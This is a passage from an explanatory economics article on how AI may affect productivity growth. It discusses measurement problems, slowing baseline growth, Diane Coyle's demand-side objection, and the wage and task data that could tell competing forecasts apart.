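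Some economists include these hidden investments in their forecasts. In a talk announced by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, Haskel used recent trends in spending on software, data and similar assets to estimate AI's contribution to labor productivity growth. The central estimate was up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. The gap suggests that AI's effect depends heavily on how much firms invest alongside it.

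### Counting the output of cognitive work

Even without a J-curve, statisticians struggle to measure what cognitive workers produce. Legal advice, for example, has no agreed unit comparable to a ton of steel. To separate growth in output from rising prices, they need the price of something that stays the same from year to year.

Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and takes ten hours to draft a contract. With AI the lawyer takes five hours, and the price of the contract falls from $3,000 to $1,500. If statisticians track the price of a contract, they will conclude that the lawyer now produces twice as much per hour. If they track the hourly fee, which hasn't changed, they will conclude that output has fallen by half along with the hours, and the statistics will show no gain in productivity.

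Software that a firm writes for itself creates a similar problem. Nobody buys it, so statisticians usually value it at what it cost to write. If programmers write twice as much useful software in the same hours, its measured value hardly changes. Programming is among the jobs where people use AI most, so part of the productivity gain from AI may not appear in the statistics until the software makes some other product cheaper or better.

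GDP also leaves out much of what people do for themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a medical test or fill in a tax form gets something of value without a sale. If the chatbot replaces a paid adviser, GDP may even fall. Korinek and colleagues exclude these home uses from their scenarios because GDP largely misses their value.

Measurement errors can't explain everything, however. An error affects measured productivity growth only if it gets bigger every year, since a constant error lowers measured productivity by the same proportion every year. Statisticians have mismeasured legal and medical work for decades. AI would create a new puzzle only if it greatly increased the share of output that they miss.

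### Replacing gains that fade

All the forecasts so far compare an economy with AI to one without it. The economy without AI may slow down if the gains from computers and earlier machine learning are running out, as Baily, Byrne and colleagues warn.

The loss would cancel the whole gain from AI if growth slowed by as much as it did after the information technology boom. According to Aghion and Bunel, US productivity growth was 1.4% a year before that boom, 2.2% during it and 1.0% in the decade after, a fall of 1.2 points. Their forecast for AI, 0.68 points of TFP, is also about 1.2 points of labor productivity by the rough conversion above.

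A smaller slowdown is easier to imagine today. Productivity has grown 0.8 points a year faster since late 2019 than it did in the previous twelve years. If the Federal Reserve economists are right that generative AI caused little of this increase, most of it came from something else, which may not last. If the increase disappeared, AI would have to add 0.8 points a year to keep growth at its current rate. That is near the top of the OECD range of 0.4 to 0.9 points, converted to labor productivity.

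Jones and Tonetti find that most past productivity growth depended on automating new tasks, which is a more general reason not to treat growth without AI as guaranteed. A baseline of 2% growth already assumes that firms will keep finding tasks to automate. If AI is now the main way of doing that, adding its contribution to the 2% counts some growth twice.

Aghion and Bunel think weak competition helped end the computer boom. In their account, a few large technology companies first raised productivity and then discouraged new firms from entering their markets. With AI, large companies control much of the data and computing power from the start, so the harm could come sooner. They note that others blame measurement or the fact that recent digital inventions mostly improved entertainment.

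### What people will want

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, makes a different objection in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). She points out that almost all economic studies of AI examine how much more people could produce, and few examine what people would want the extra output for. In her view, growth comes from solving new problems that people care about, and a technology stops driving growth once it has solved a problem cheaply.

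Coyle's examples are printing and electricity. In the middle of the nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light, and by the late twentieth century they had to work less than half a second. Yet generating electricity accounts for only about 2% of UK GDP today, and printing for 0.5%. Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way as its output becomes cheap, and people to spend relatively more on other things, perhaps on trust, personal relationships and handmade goods.

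The growth formulas already include much of this, at least when σ is below one. But a small share of GDP doesn't mean that a technology did little for growth. Cheap light made people much richer, and it takes a small share of their income because its price fell so far. Coyle's figures are good evidence that AI companies may not earn a large part of national income forever, but weaker evidence that AI won't greatly increase that income.

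Task accounting does leave out the new wants she points to. Acemoglu's formula measures savings on the tasks people do today. A forecaster in 1890 who estimated the value of electricity from the price of candles would have missed most of the benefit, which came from products such as refrigerators and films that nobody was yet buying. New products could make the gain from AI much larger than the formula suggests, but only if people want them enough to pay for them or give up time for them. More supply is not always enough, since the flood of new apps did not increase how much people used new apps.

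Demand could also fall short if AI quickly puts many office workers out of work. They will spend less, and companies may sell less even though they can produce more. Korinek and colleagues leave this out of their model, so the extreme scenario combines 12% unemployment with 15% growth. A real economy would have difficulty sustaining both without large income transfers to the people who lost their jobs.

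### Data that would separate the forecasts

The next year of productivity figures will probably not settle the argument. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the difference appears after 2027. Even in 2029, the modest scenario has GDP growing only 0.4 points faster than it would without AI, about the size of an ordinary revision to GDP data. The substantial scenario would be easy to recognize, because its 5.4% growth would exceed that of any year in the 1990s boom.

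Data on how people work could narrow the range sooner. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will do 4.6% of the economy's tasks after ten years, while the three scenarios imply 4%, 12% and 30% by 2030, starting from 1.4% in mid-2026. Regularly surveying workers on what share of their tasks they do with AI, and how long those tasks take including checking, would show which path the economy is on. Counting the firms that use AI is much less useful, because a firm where one employee uses it counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

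Wages would be another early sign. In the substantial scenario, pay in jobs such as construction and nursing assistance rises about 6% relative to pay in cognitive jobs by 2030, and in the extreme scenario it rises about 50%. In the modest scenario, the difference is less than 1%. Relative wages also respond to immigration and minimum-wage laws, so the shift would be stronger evidence of AI's effect if it were largest in the places and industries where people use AI most.

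Economists should look at total factor productivity (TFP) to find out whether AI is raising productivity or only attracting investment. A data center boom can raise labor productivity just by increasing capital per hour worked. If TFP growth also speeds up, mainly in industries that use AI rather than build it, the gains are spreading.

None of these signs would show whether the higher growth will last, which depends on what happens after adoption levels off. Suppose that by 2032 people do 20% of all work with AI, and the share then stays there for several years. If productivity growth falls back to its old rate, AI has had a level effect, however large. If growth stays high, either AI is still getting much better at the same tasks or new ideas are arriving faster. Economists could tell these two apart by looking at industries that use little AI but benefit from others' inventions, such as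 farms that plant better seeds or builders who install cheaper batteries. A lasting rise in productivity growth there would be strong evidence that AI has sped up invention.
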